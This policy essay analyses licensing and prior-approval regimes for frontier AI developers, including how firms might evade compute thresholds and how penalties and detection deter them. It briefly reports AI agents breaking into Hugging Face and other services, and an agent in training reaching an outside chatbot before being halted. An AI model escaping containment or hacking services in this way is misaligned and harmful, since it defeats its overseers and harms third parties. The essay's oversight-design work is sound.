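Reviews still unfinished at the deadline would probably include a high share of the dangerous models. Reviewers take longest over unfamiliar abilities, conflicting test results and incomplete files, so automatic approval would favour the models they were least sure about. A developer could also exploit the deadline by sending an incomplete file or applying at the same time as its competitors. The law could start the review period only once the file was complete, but officials could then delay a model indefinitely by asking for more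 documents. Letting officials pause the review once, with written reasons, would limit both tactics.

Deadlines may also affect the reviews that finish in time. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. Missing those deadlines did not lead to automatic approval, and reviewers might well hurry more where it does.

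Treating a regulator's silence as approval is tolerable for drug trials because the FDA can still halt a trial after it has begun. An AI regulator could likewise order Marlow to switch off a model on its own servers, but it could not recall published weights. Automatic approval could therefore apply to small updates and limited releases, while publishing weights would always require explicit approval.

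If the agency missed the deadline for one of those explicit decisions, the case could go to a named senior official, who would have ten days to decide and publish the reasons. Otherwise, Marlow would have to sue. American courts can already order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the eight weeks it takes a competitor to release its next model.

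## Evasion, detection and penalties

If each day of review costs Marlow $10 million, avoiding a 50-day review would save it $500 million. Marlow could avoid review legally, for example by training a model slightly smaller than the law covers, or illegally, for example by hiding a run.

### What each regime tempts a developer to do

Project approval applies to individual training runs, so a developer can avoid it by changing a run or its description. The developer could stop training just below the threshold for approval, divide a project into parts too small to need a permit, or call a new model an update. Engineers acting in good faith also disagree about these boundaries, so a developer that evades approval deliberately can claim it made an honest judgment.

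If the law requires approval only before release, as the MONITOR Act would, Marlow could avoid it by keeping its best model for its own staff. The temptation grows as models get better at AI research, because a model that speeds up Marlow's next project could be worth more inside the company than on sale. This may be harder to do under European law. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release falls outside the EU's AI Act.

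Marlow could also train its model in a country with no such rule. A law on releases would still apply when it sold the model at home, but a law on training might not.

Under an entity licence, Marlow would gain nothing by renaming a run, but it could gain by moving work to an unlicensed company. Courts can treat Marlow and an affiliate as one business, but an independent partner is harder to deal with. Something similar happens legally in American banking. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets face a cap on the fees they charge merchants for debit card payments. Financial technology companies keep the higher fees by working with banks below that size (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). Marlow could similarly pay an unlicensed laboratory to do its riskiest training and then buy the result.

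Licensed firms also have a reason to spend more effort on what inspectors see than on the rest of their work. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, could have resolved many of its supervisors' findings by writing better documents. A company has most reason to be careful while it is applying for a licence. Once it has one that lasts several years, it can take more risk, and customers may treat the licence as proof that its products are safe.

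A valuable licence may make a company more careful because the company has more to lose. The economist Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks took more risk after competition had reduced the value of their charters. But a licence only has this effect if the company believes the regulator might take it away.

### Firms that stop just below the line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what legislators care about and what officials can measure. A firm can often avoid the threshold by reducing the measured quantity without reducing the danger, as researchers have found in several industries.

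American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a merger above a certain value. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below that threshold. The researchers' summary of an earlier version, published under the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), explains why chance is an unlikely cause. The cluster of deals moves with the threshold, which changes every year, and it does not appear among hotel and property deals, which never need notification. Deals just below the threshold were also more likely to be between direct competitors, and those are the deals the authorities would most want to examine.

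Companies did this even though an investigation was far from certain. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that in one recent year the agencies investigated about 8.4% of the deals within $50 million above the threshold. Companies were presumably also trying to avoid the paperwork and the wait.

Banks also respond to regulatory thresholds. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra duties on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that banks then clustered just below both figures. They had not done so before the Act, and they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began. The clusters shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes how banks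 slowed their growth under an earlier rule to stay below $250 million in assets, where a stricter review of their lending began.

Even a small cost can lead firms to avoid a regulatory threshold. Alvero and colleagues estimate that crossing the $10 billion threshold cost a bank the equivalent of a 0.41% tax on its profits, or about $660,000 a year for a bank of that size at the profit rate they assume. Only banks near the threshold shrank to avoid it, because a much larger bank would have had to give up too much business.

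Many French companies that also seemed to be staying small to avoid regulation had in fact under-reported their workforce. Many duties begin at 50 employees, and far more companies report 49 on their tax returns than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) used this pattern to estimate what French labour law costs. But when IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* counted workers from administrative records that cover all employees, the peak at 49 disappeared. The companies that misreported appear to have faced little penalty.

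An AI developer could evade a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping a run just below it or by under-reporting the run's size. If Marlow planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little ability, whereas a developer planning 10^27 would have to give up nine-tenths of its run. Ansari finds that no existing compute rule includes an independent technical way to check the reported figure or whether a developer has disclosed every run that counts.

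In the clearest documented case of threshold avoidance in AI, Nvidia modified a chip to stay under a US export limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. The government tightened the rule a year later, but by then DeepSeek and others had bought chips of this kind, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on them.

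There is no comparable public case of a developer keeping a model below a compute threshold to escape a rule, and one would be hard to recognise. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was avoiding regulation, and better methods and smaller models could explain the figure. But a law requiring a permit above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models even with no one evading it, and a developer that was evading it could offer the same explanation.

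Statistics would not help much, because there are too few models. If ten models would normally fall just below the threshold and investigators found 14, the same 40% excess as in the merger study, chance alone would produce a count at least that high about one time in seven.

Legislators could lower the threshold so that leading developers cannot easily stay under it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks objects to one such proposal because its threshold, 10^25 operations, is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller developers. The evidence from banks suggests that avoidance would also shift to those smaller developers, because they would be the ones near the threshold.

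### When breaking the rule pays

A simple condition describes when a company that cares only about money will comply:

p × S ≥ G

To deter a breach, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the company's gain from breaking the rule, or pS ≥ G. Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the breach, S is the penalty it actually imposes and G is the gain. If a company gains $500 million by skipping a review and has a one in four chance of getting caught, S must be at least $2 billion.

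If Marlow's worldwide turnover is $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $300 million. With a one in four chance of detection, the expected fine is $75 million. Marlow would gain $500 million by breaking the rule, so it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

The table shows the penalty needed to offset a $500 million gain and the company turnover at which a 3% fine would equal that penalty.

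| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Turnover at which 3% is enough |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $5 billion | $167 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $67 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $33 billion |
| 100% | $500 million | $17 billion |

A fine based on turnover deters large, diversified companies such as Google much better than ambitious young developers with modest sales. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter any of them on its own, although a company that is caught would also face bad publicity and angry customers.

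The regulator can also take away the gain. If Marlow keeps its $500 million only when it escapes detection, the condition becomes p × S ≥ (1 − p) × G, and the necessary fine falls from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo storage app company, delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Deleting a model would take away less of the gain if the developer had already used it to build a better one.

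The maximum fine matters less than what the company expects to pay. If Marlow thinks officials will settle for a third of the maximum, its S is $100 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. It wants the law to direct agencies to impose penalties, so that the consequences do not depend on politics.

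The condition leaves out the interests of Marlow's managers, who may care more about their own bonuses and careers than about a fine that shareholders pay. This is a reason to make named executives personally responsible. The condition also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. A large fine might have led Anthropic to search its records earlier for the January incident, which it overlooked until August, but it could also lead a less careful company not to search at all.

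Regulators can encourage developers to report their own breaches by reducing the penalty for those who do. With a one in four chance of detection and a $2 billion penalty, hiding a breach costs Marlow $500 million on average, so Marlow saves money by reporting it if the reduced penalty is below that amount. But Marlow must not be able to profit by breaking the rule and reporting it afterwards, so a regulator would usually have to take back the gain from the breach as well.

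### Withdrawing a licence or blocking a model

On paper, withdrawing an entity licence is a much larger penalty than any fine. Suppose Marlow's licence is worth $50 billion to the company, and a breach has a one in four chance of being detected. The threat of withdrawal is enough to deter a breach worth $500 million to Marlow if it expects the regulator to withdraw the licence in one out of 25 detected cases.

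A leading developer might reasonably expect the chance to be lower than that, because the features that make the licence so valuable to the company also make withdrawal harmful to everyone else. Withdrawal would cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, quite possibly including hospitals, cyber defenders and the government itself, and leave fewer competitors in an industry that already has very few. Someone would also have to guard the model weights while the staff looked for other jobs.

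This problem has come up in accounting. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Andersen gave up its right to audit public companies and collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year, prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG, another of the five, to trial over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring. If KPMG had also collapsed, large companies would have had only three of the five firms left to choose from.

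Blocking one model does far less damage than closing a whole company. Marlow's customers could keep using the previous model or switch to a competitor's for a few weeks, and the company would still have income and staff to fix the problem. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and it is hard to imagine any government closing and reopening a company that quickly. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, treats a standing government veto over releases as the status quo.

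Blocking a release can also be a heavy penalty. At $10 million a day, a 200-day delay would cost Marlow the $2 billion that the deterrence condition requires. The cost could be higher, because its rivals might each have released three newer models by then. But blocking a release would not deter a developer that wants to use the model only internally or has already published the weights. If officials can delay a safe model to punish an unrelated breach, the law should make that power explicit and limit it, or every safety review could become a negotiation over something else.

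Regulators have several penalties that are harsher than a fine but don't close the company. A limit on growth may be one of the most useful for AI. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it fixed its management. The bank stayed open throughout, so the Federal Reserve could keep the cap in place until June 2025 without harming depositors.

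| Penalty | What it would cost Marlow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fine until a fault is fixed | Money, in proportion to the delay | Small beside a developer's spending |
| Removal of a responsible executive | The executive's career, and some disruption | The company may simply appoint someone similar |
| Outside monitor at Marlow's expense | Privacy and management time | Depends on the monitor's skill |
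| Shorter licence | More frequent renewals | Weak if renewal is a formality |
| Cap on computing for new training | Its place at the frontier | Inspectors must be able to check the cap |
| Ban on new runs or releases until a fault is fixed | Time, while rivals continue | Hard to keep up if the fault takes years to fix |
| Deletion of a model | The gain from the breach | Useless if copies exist elsewhere |

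The last three penalties are easier to impose than withdrawing the licence because customers could mostly keep their products. A cap on training would badly hurt a frontier developer within months, but its existing models would keep running.

Officials could use any of these powers for favouritism. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that only the government impose binding consequences, including in emergencies that existing standards do not cover, but that its emergency powers be subject to prompt court review. That review probably makes penalties more credible, since officials will be more willing to use a power they expect a court to uphold.

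### Raising the chance of detection

When the law caps fines and withdrawal is unlikely, the regulator does better to raise p, the chance of detection. Doubling it from a quarter to a half has the same effect on Marlow as doubling the fine, and nobody has to defend a $4 billion penalty in court.

Combining several weak detection methods raises the chance of catching a breach. Suppose an inspection has a 25% chance of finding a particular breach, staff have a 20% chance of reporting it, and computing records have a 30% chance of revealing it. If these are independent, Marlow has a 42% chance of escaping all three (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7). The chance of detection is then 58%, and the necessary penalty falls from $2 billion to about $860 million. But a company that fooled its inspectors might also have intimidated its staff, so the true chance of detection would probably be lower.

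The law also has to require companies to report the right events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California took the position that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's approach relies on companies to disclose their practices and on officials to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) concludes that the state will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

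The EU has a similar gap. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* treats the Hugging Face breach as reportable under the AI Act and describes two other incidents that came to light later. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason. These cases mean that p can be close to zero for an event a regulator would certainly want to know about, though they do not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

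**Whistleblowers** can reveal what inspectors would not think to look for, because a large training run involves many people and one of them may know that its official description is false. SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who noticed an undeclared run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

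Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade staff to report breaches in an industry where they own valuable shares. An employee with $10 million of Marlow stock could lose much of it by reporting a serious breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of what it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, someone who exposed a breach that led to a $300 million fine would receive $30 million to $90 million. Rewards of that size would attract weak or malicious claims, and the regulator would need staff to sort through them.

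Outsiders working inside a company can do some of the work of employee whistleblowers without risking their careers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Since this is voluntary, a company planning a breach could end the arrangement first, but ending it suddenly would at least give the regulator a reason to investigate that company.

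Chip and cloud records make a large training run harder to hide. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every use of its chips. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but they argue that additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If Marlow's chips can perform 10^27 operations a year, 6% is 6 × 10^25, too little for a hidden run above 10^26. For a company with as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 6% would be enough for nearly eight runs of 10^26 operations.

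*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* concludes that regulators would struggle to detect a run divided among several cloud providers unless those providers shared information, though it says it is unclear how likely developers are to try this. Requiring every large provider to report to the same office would deal with much of the problem within one country.

When the work crosses a border, a regulator in one country may see only part of it. Banking regulators learned this from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was registered in Luxembourg, ran much of its business through the Cayman Islands and had its headquarters in London. No single supervisor was responsible for the whole group. Regulators in several countries closed it together in July 1991, after auditors found fraud on a huge scale. The following year, the international committee of bank supervisors agreed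 that one home authority should oversee all of an international bank, and that other countries could refuse entry to a bank without such oversight.

AI regulators could adopt the same rule. If Marlow trained a model abroad, its home regulator would have the right to see the records, and developers from a country that refused access could lose entry to the larger markets. The rule suits entity licensing particularly well, because the licence can cover everything a company does in any country. Regulators that approve projects would have to agree on what counts as the same project and which of them should approve it.

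Belfield suggests that governments could persuade developers to join the oversight scheme by making it a condition of access to the latest chips, which are scarce. A developer that moved abroad to avoid inspection would then have to train on older hardware, which would reduce G instead of raising p. This works only while a few allied countries control the supply. It would have less effect on a developer that already owned enough chips, and a country able to make its own could ignore the condition.

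## Licensing the firm and approving its riskiest projects

Some regulators license an organisation and then require it to get further approval for certain projects, as the HFEA does for mitochondrial donation. They must decide which questions they can settle once for the whole organisation and which arise anew with each project. The rules for British animal research, American pathogen laboratories and American space launches divide these questions very differently.

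### Three licences for one animal experiment

A British scientist who wants to test a drug on mice needs three licences under a 1986 Act. The establishment licence covers the place, the project licence covers the programme of work, and the personal licence covers the procedures the scientist may carry out and the species they may use. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit issues all three in England, Scotland and Wales.

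Inspectors weigh a project's likely benefits against the suffering it would cause, and ask whether the researchers could use fewer animals or none. They don't have to reassess the cages or the scientist's training, because the other two licences cover those. The unit's 2024 annual report gives the caseload.

| Licence | In force at the end of 2024 | Granted in 2024 | Amendments in 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
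| Establishment | 134 | 2 | 3,440 |
| Project | 2,315 | 472 | 905 |
| Personal | 13,311 | 2,164 | 738 |

The unit allows 40 working days to review a new project or an amendment, and 55 for a complex new project. It had about eight licensing inspectors, so each handled roughly 170 new projects and project amendments in the year.

The establishment licence needed about 26 amendments per establishment, though it was supposed to be the stable part of the system. The amendments covered matters such as which rooms could hold animals and who held certain posts. An AI regulator that listed every server room and manager in Marlow's entity licence would create the same paperwork.

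In 2024 the unit confirmed 146 breaches. Establishments had reported 101 of them, and another 36 emerged from the reports that project holders must file when they have exceeded a limit or probably have. The unit also audited 68 establishments, usually for a day each and with notice in all but ten cases, and these audits found only four breaches. These figures can't show how many breaches went unreported. Almost half the confirmed breaches involved breaking the terms of a project licence, often because staff had not understood what it allowed.

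Three-quarters of the cases ended with only advice from an inspector. Animal Aid's *Non-compliances reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) annual report* claims that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming an animal in a laboratory. Animal Aid campaigns against such experiments, but the official figures also show mild enforcement. The toughest remedies in 2024 were two compliance notices, which are orders to fix a specific problem.

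### Registered laboratories and restricted experiments

An American laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. Registration lasts up to three years and covers particular pathogens, rooms and people. The FBI vets everyone with access. About 230 organisations were registered in the early 2020s.

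A registered laboratory can do most experiments without asking about each one, but it needs separate approval for a short list of restricted experiments. One category is giving a listed pathogen resistance to a drug, if the pathogen is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control. Another is building DNA that contains the genes for certain extremely lethal toxins. In 2021 the government added experiments that create hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The regulations require a written decision but set no deadline for it.

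CDC staff published a review of these requests in the journal *Health Security* in 2015. Laboratories sent in just over 600 requests between 2006 and 2013, but only about 90 of the experiments needed approval, and the laboratories could have done the rest without asking. The CDC approved about a third of the 90. Its refusal rate was far higher than the HFEA's, probably because the list of experiments that need approval is short and made up of ones that are hard to justify.

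Registered laboratories have still had serious failures. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university did not report it until 2007, after a campaign group had asked for its records. The CDC then suspended all the university's work on listed pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, believing it had killed the bacteria with radiation. Nearly 200 laboratories received samples. A list of dangerous experiments would not have included killing the bacteria, because it was a routine step.

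The list also did not require approval for experiments that make a virus more transmissible, because its restricted categories dealt with drug resistance and toxins. In 2011, for example, researchers in the Netherlands and Wisconsin announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The government later created separate reviews for such research but tied them to federal funding, so they did not cover privately funded work.

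### From single launches to operators

The FAA licenses commercial space launches. Its older rules offered one licence for particular launches and another for a range of similar launches from one site. In March 2021, a rule known as Part 450 replaced both with an operator licence, which can cover many flights of one family of vehicles, from several sites, for up to five years. Companies with older licences had until March 2026 to switch.

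The operator licence works because the FAA can limit the expected number of public casualties, which must not exceed one in 10,000 per launch. The FAA approves the operator's method of calculating that risk, and the operator applies the method to each flight and submits the results. The operator must have its licence modified before making a change that matters to public safety.

The FAA licensed 148 launches and re-entries in the 2024 fiscal year. If each had carried the maximum public risk the FAA allows, activity at that rate would cause one public casualty about every 68 years on average. An AI regulator can't make a similar calculation for training runs, so it has less reason to approve a method once and trust the company to apply it.

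By law the FAA has 180 days to decide on a licence application it has accepted, but companies complain that the months of discussion before acceptance don't count toward the limit. Once a company has its licence, the FAA can act much faster. When the upper stage of a Falcon 9 failed in July 2024, the agency grounded the rocket, which had been flying several times a week, and let it resume flights about two weeks later.

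In December 2020 SpaceX asked the FAA to waive the public risk limit for a Starship prototype, was refused, and launched anyway. In 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 over two other launches, saying SpaceX had used a control room and a fuel facility before the agency approved them. Fines that small would hardly deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Prior approval also did not make every flight safe. Starship's seventh test, in January 2025, had FAA authorisation but still scattered debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands, forcing airliners to divert.

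### AI proposals since 2023

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that a government would need safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strictest of their enforcement options, and they worried that using it too early would burden developers more than the risk justified. They left open how much a law would regulate the firm and how much it would regulate the model.

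*Certified Safe* (2024) filled in many of the details with a scheme based on the FAA's certification of aircraft types. Under this scheme, Marlow would need a training authorisation before its large run. The application would include a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities would develop and proof of agreed security measures. During the run, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and Marlow would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passed, Marlow would receive a deployment card setting out the conditions of use and the company's continuing duties.

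The case for modelling the scheme on aviation is weaker than it looks. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the two crashes of the 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified, because they happened abroad.

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, went further. It proposed licences for training models, for running large computing clusters and for putting approved models to new uses. It also proposed banning some work outright, including developing AI that improves other AI and systems that can break out of their environments. ControlAI wanted to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, so its licences were for work short of superintelligence that remained legal.

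The main change since then concerns companies' internal use of a model before they sell it. *Certified Safe* treated unapproved internal use as a way for firms to evade the scheme. Newer proposals call for separate controls on internal use, because a model can now do much of the work of building its successor.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation at the end of November, including a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, as Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the company, and a government power to block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call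 for limits*, 2026). The audits and evaluators would supervise the company, while the wait and the power to block would apply to particular models.

A 90-day wait would have a much larger effect than a 14-day wait. Anthropic has released a new leading model about every eight weeks, so by the time one became available for research after 90 days, its successor would already have been on sale for about a month.

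In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a longer delay, under which companies could automate research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Ideally, they would move to a limit on each company's total risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month, judged by outside assessors. That would be an entity-level rule with no list of projects. But a company that stayed just under 1% every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and five such companies together would run about 45%. That makes 1% a month hard to defend as a safe level, and assessors who can't yet agree whether a model is dangerous would struggle to tell 1% from 3%.

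Developers themselves now want some of this in law. In September OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and checks before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The bills described earlier would enact different parts of that list.

### Turning OpenAI's controls into licence conditions

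OpenAI already runs something like a two-layer regime inside the company, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

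A model in research works inside an isolated environment, but once staff start using it for ordinary work, they can connect it to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour before allowing this internal use, partly by replaying records of real programming tasks.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate system for stopping a model that misbehaves during research. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the sampling used in reinforcement learning, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself breaks down. Pre-training mostly involves no such output, so a licence would presumably need a separate condition for halting pre-training.

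The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. On 20 September an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it was stopped. A licence should therefore limit the time between the alert and the halt. If a duty officer had not decided within, say, ten minutes, the job would stop automatically, and the officer could restart it later.

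Several other changes would make these controls binding:

- The internal advisory group would have to examine every move to a new stage and send its reasons to the regulator, including any dissent.
- Inspectors would order unannounced halts and time them.
- OpenAI could not weaken a test or a safeguard without telling the regulator first.
- It would have to report every breach of containment. Its present policy is to disclose failures where that is possible and appropriate.

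OpenAI can currently rewrite its own safety rules. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also judges whether a model has reached that level. A licence could make that decision a hold point, as in nuclear regulation, where work cannot continue without the regulator's approval.

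The regulator should be careful about copying one company's design into every licence. Another developer might contain its models better with a different system, and halting in 35 seconds may turn out to be too slow. Conditions that set a result, such as a maximum time to halt, would let developers choose their own systems and let the regulator shorten the limit if needed.

### Five cases

Prior approval is most useful when a mistake would be hard to reverse and the reviewer can learn something relevant before the work starts. If only one of these is true, notification or the licence alone is often enough. The table applies this test to five cases, assuming frontier developers already need a licence.

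| Case | Treatment | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A routine fine-tune | Licence only | A new kind of task, or a jump in a test score |
| A firm's largest run yet | Prior approval of containment and security | A run well within the size already approved |
| Research run mainly by AI agents | Prior approval, once for each model | A person decides on each large experiment |
| A new company's first large run | Notification, 30 days ahead | A run at or beyond the frontier |
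| An open-weight release | Prior approval, never by silence | Equally capable weights are already public |

Marlow's four small corrections are **routine fine-tunes**. The company can withdraw a bad one within minutes, and its own tests would already have covered most of what a reviewer could examine. Marlow should record each change, and inspectors should check a sample.

Before the largest training run yet, the reviewer should judge only containment, security and the means of stopping the run, and assess the model's abilities at later hold points. A company could reach a much larger size in small steps, so the law should require each run to be compared with the largest one the regulator has approved.

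Reinforcement learning runs need their own record, because even the largest can be small compared with pre-training. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs in August but continued smaller training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A regulator could also hold back the largest runs without shutting down the company's research.

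Research run by AI agents is the hardest case to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent improving a training pipeline would count, or an agent running experiments and picking the best results. He is sceptical of new regulation in general but finds it more practical to require an evaluation before a model helps to build its successor.

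One workable test is whether agents can start experiments above a set size without a person agreeing to each one. Inspectors could check the records of who authorised each job. They would also need to check how long people spent deciding, since an engineer who approves 500 experiments in an afternoon is not directing the research. Requiring the regulator's approval makes sense here because a model that sabotaged its successor's training could leave a fault that nobody found for months. The regulator should give approval once for each model that takes on this role, since approving every experiment would be impractical.

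When a new company plans its first large run, the regulator knows little about the company but quite a lot about the model, because others have already built similar ones. Thirty days' notice gives inspectors time to visit and to object if the security is poor. The duty to give notice has to cover companies too small to need a licence, or officials would never hear of the run. Hadfield similarly argues that the threshold for registration should be set at the limit of what the government can see, which may be well below the point at which models become dangerous. If the new company plans a run as large as any the regulator has approved elsewhere, it should need approval like everyone else.

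Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, no regulator can recall them, but testers can examine the finished model before release. They should first try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, because some people who download it will do the same. If the model without safeguards can do nothing dangerous that existing public models cannot, refusing its release would achieve very little, and notification would be enough.

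### What the second layer would cost

A two-layer regime needs more inspectors than licensing alone. Under the earlier assumptions, each of eight firms takes 5,000 hours a year to supervise, and a project's first review takes 1,500 hours. If each firm needs three approvals a year, the total is 76,000 hours, the work of about 48 inspectors. If the inspectors' knowledge of the company cuts each review to 1,000 hours, the total falls to 64,000 hours, or 40 inspectors. The FDA's software pilot suggests that such savings are real but limited.

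At $300 an hour, the smaller total costs $2.4 million per firm, or about 0.1% of what Marlow spends on research. Delaying a single release by 30 days would cost Marlow $300 million, so people who object to paying twice should worry mainly about delay. The regulator can reduce it by starting reviews early, but some of the delay is deliberate. Amodei's wait is meant to slow the company's research and would not by itself keep a model from customers.

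### Who gains from the barriers

David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI, meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since those companies could most easily afford the rules. An operator licence has a fixed cost that SpaceX can spread over more than 100 launches a year, while a new rocket company has to recover it from its first few. The number of registered pathogen laboratories fell from about 290 in 2015 to about 230 in the early 2020s. Some may have left because of the burden of compliance, although others may have merged or lost interest in the listed pathogens.

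Capture would not explain every part of the plan. A wait before using new models in research would slow the leaders most, because they have the best models to use, and the need for approval of the largest runs would also fall mainly on them. The licence itself is the greater danger to newcomers, especially if officials demand years of records that only an established company could have. A new developer could instead receive a provisional licence that limits the size of its runs, much as Britain lets a new bank open with a limit on deposits. Fees could rise with a company's computing use. The law should also forbid the regulator to refuse a licence on the grounds that the market already has enough developers.

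### Whether approval would spread

Critics also expect the list of projects that need approval to grow after every scare. The evidence for this is mixed. The American list of restricted experiments has hardly changed in two decades, and its best-known failure was that it was too short. Space launch regulation has moved away from approving particular launches and towards licensing operators. Cruelty Free International's *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches* reports a 24% rise in active British project licences in 2024, but the number granted that year rose by less than 3%. Officials should track new decisions, because those determine how much work they have.

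Applicants and technology can also increase the caseload. Most of the laboratories that wrote to the CDC did not need its approval. Nervous developers would also ask about projects that don't need approval, so an AI regulator should tell them within a few days whether a project does. Technology adds to the caseload mainly when the compute threshold is fixed, which is a reason to tie the threshold to the compute used to train the largest models.

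Legislators could also make each approval requirement expire after three years unless the regulator published what its reviews had found and asked for a renewal. If reviewers had examined 50 large runs and never required a change, that would show only that the rate of problems is probably below 6%. This might justify replacing approval with notification for training runs that a company can stop, but for open-weight releases one failure in 50 could be far too many.
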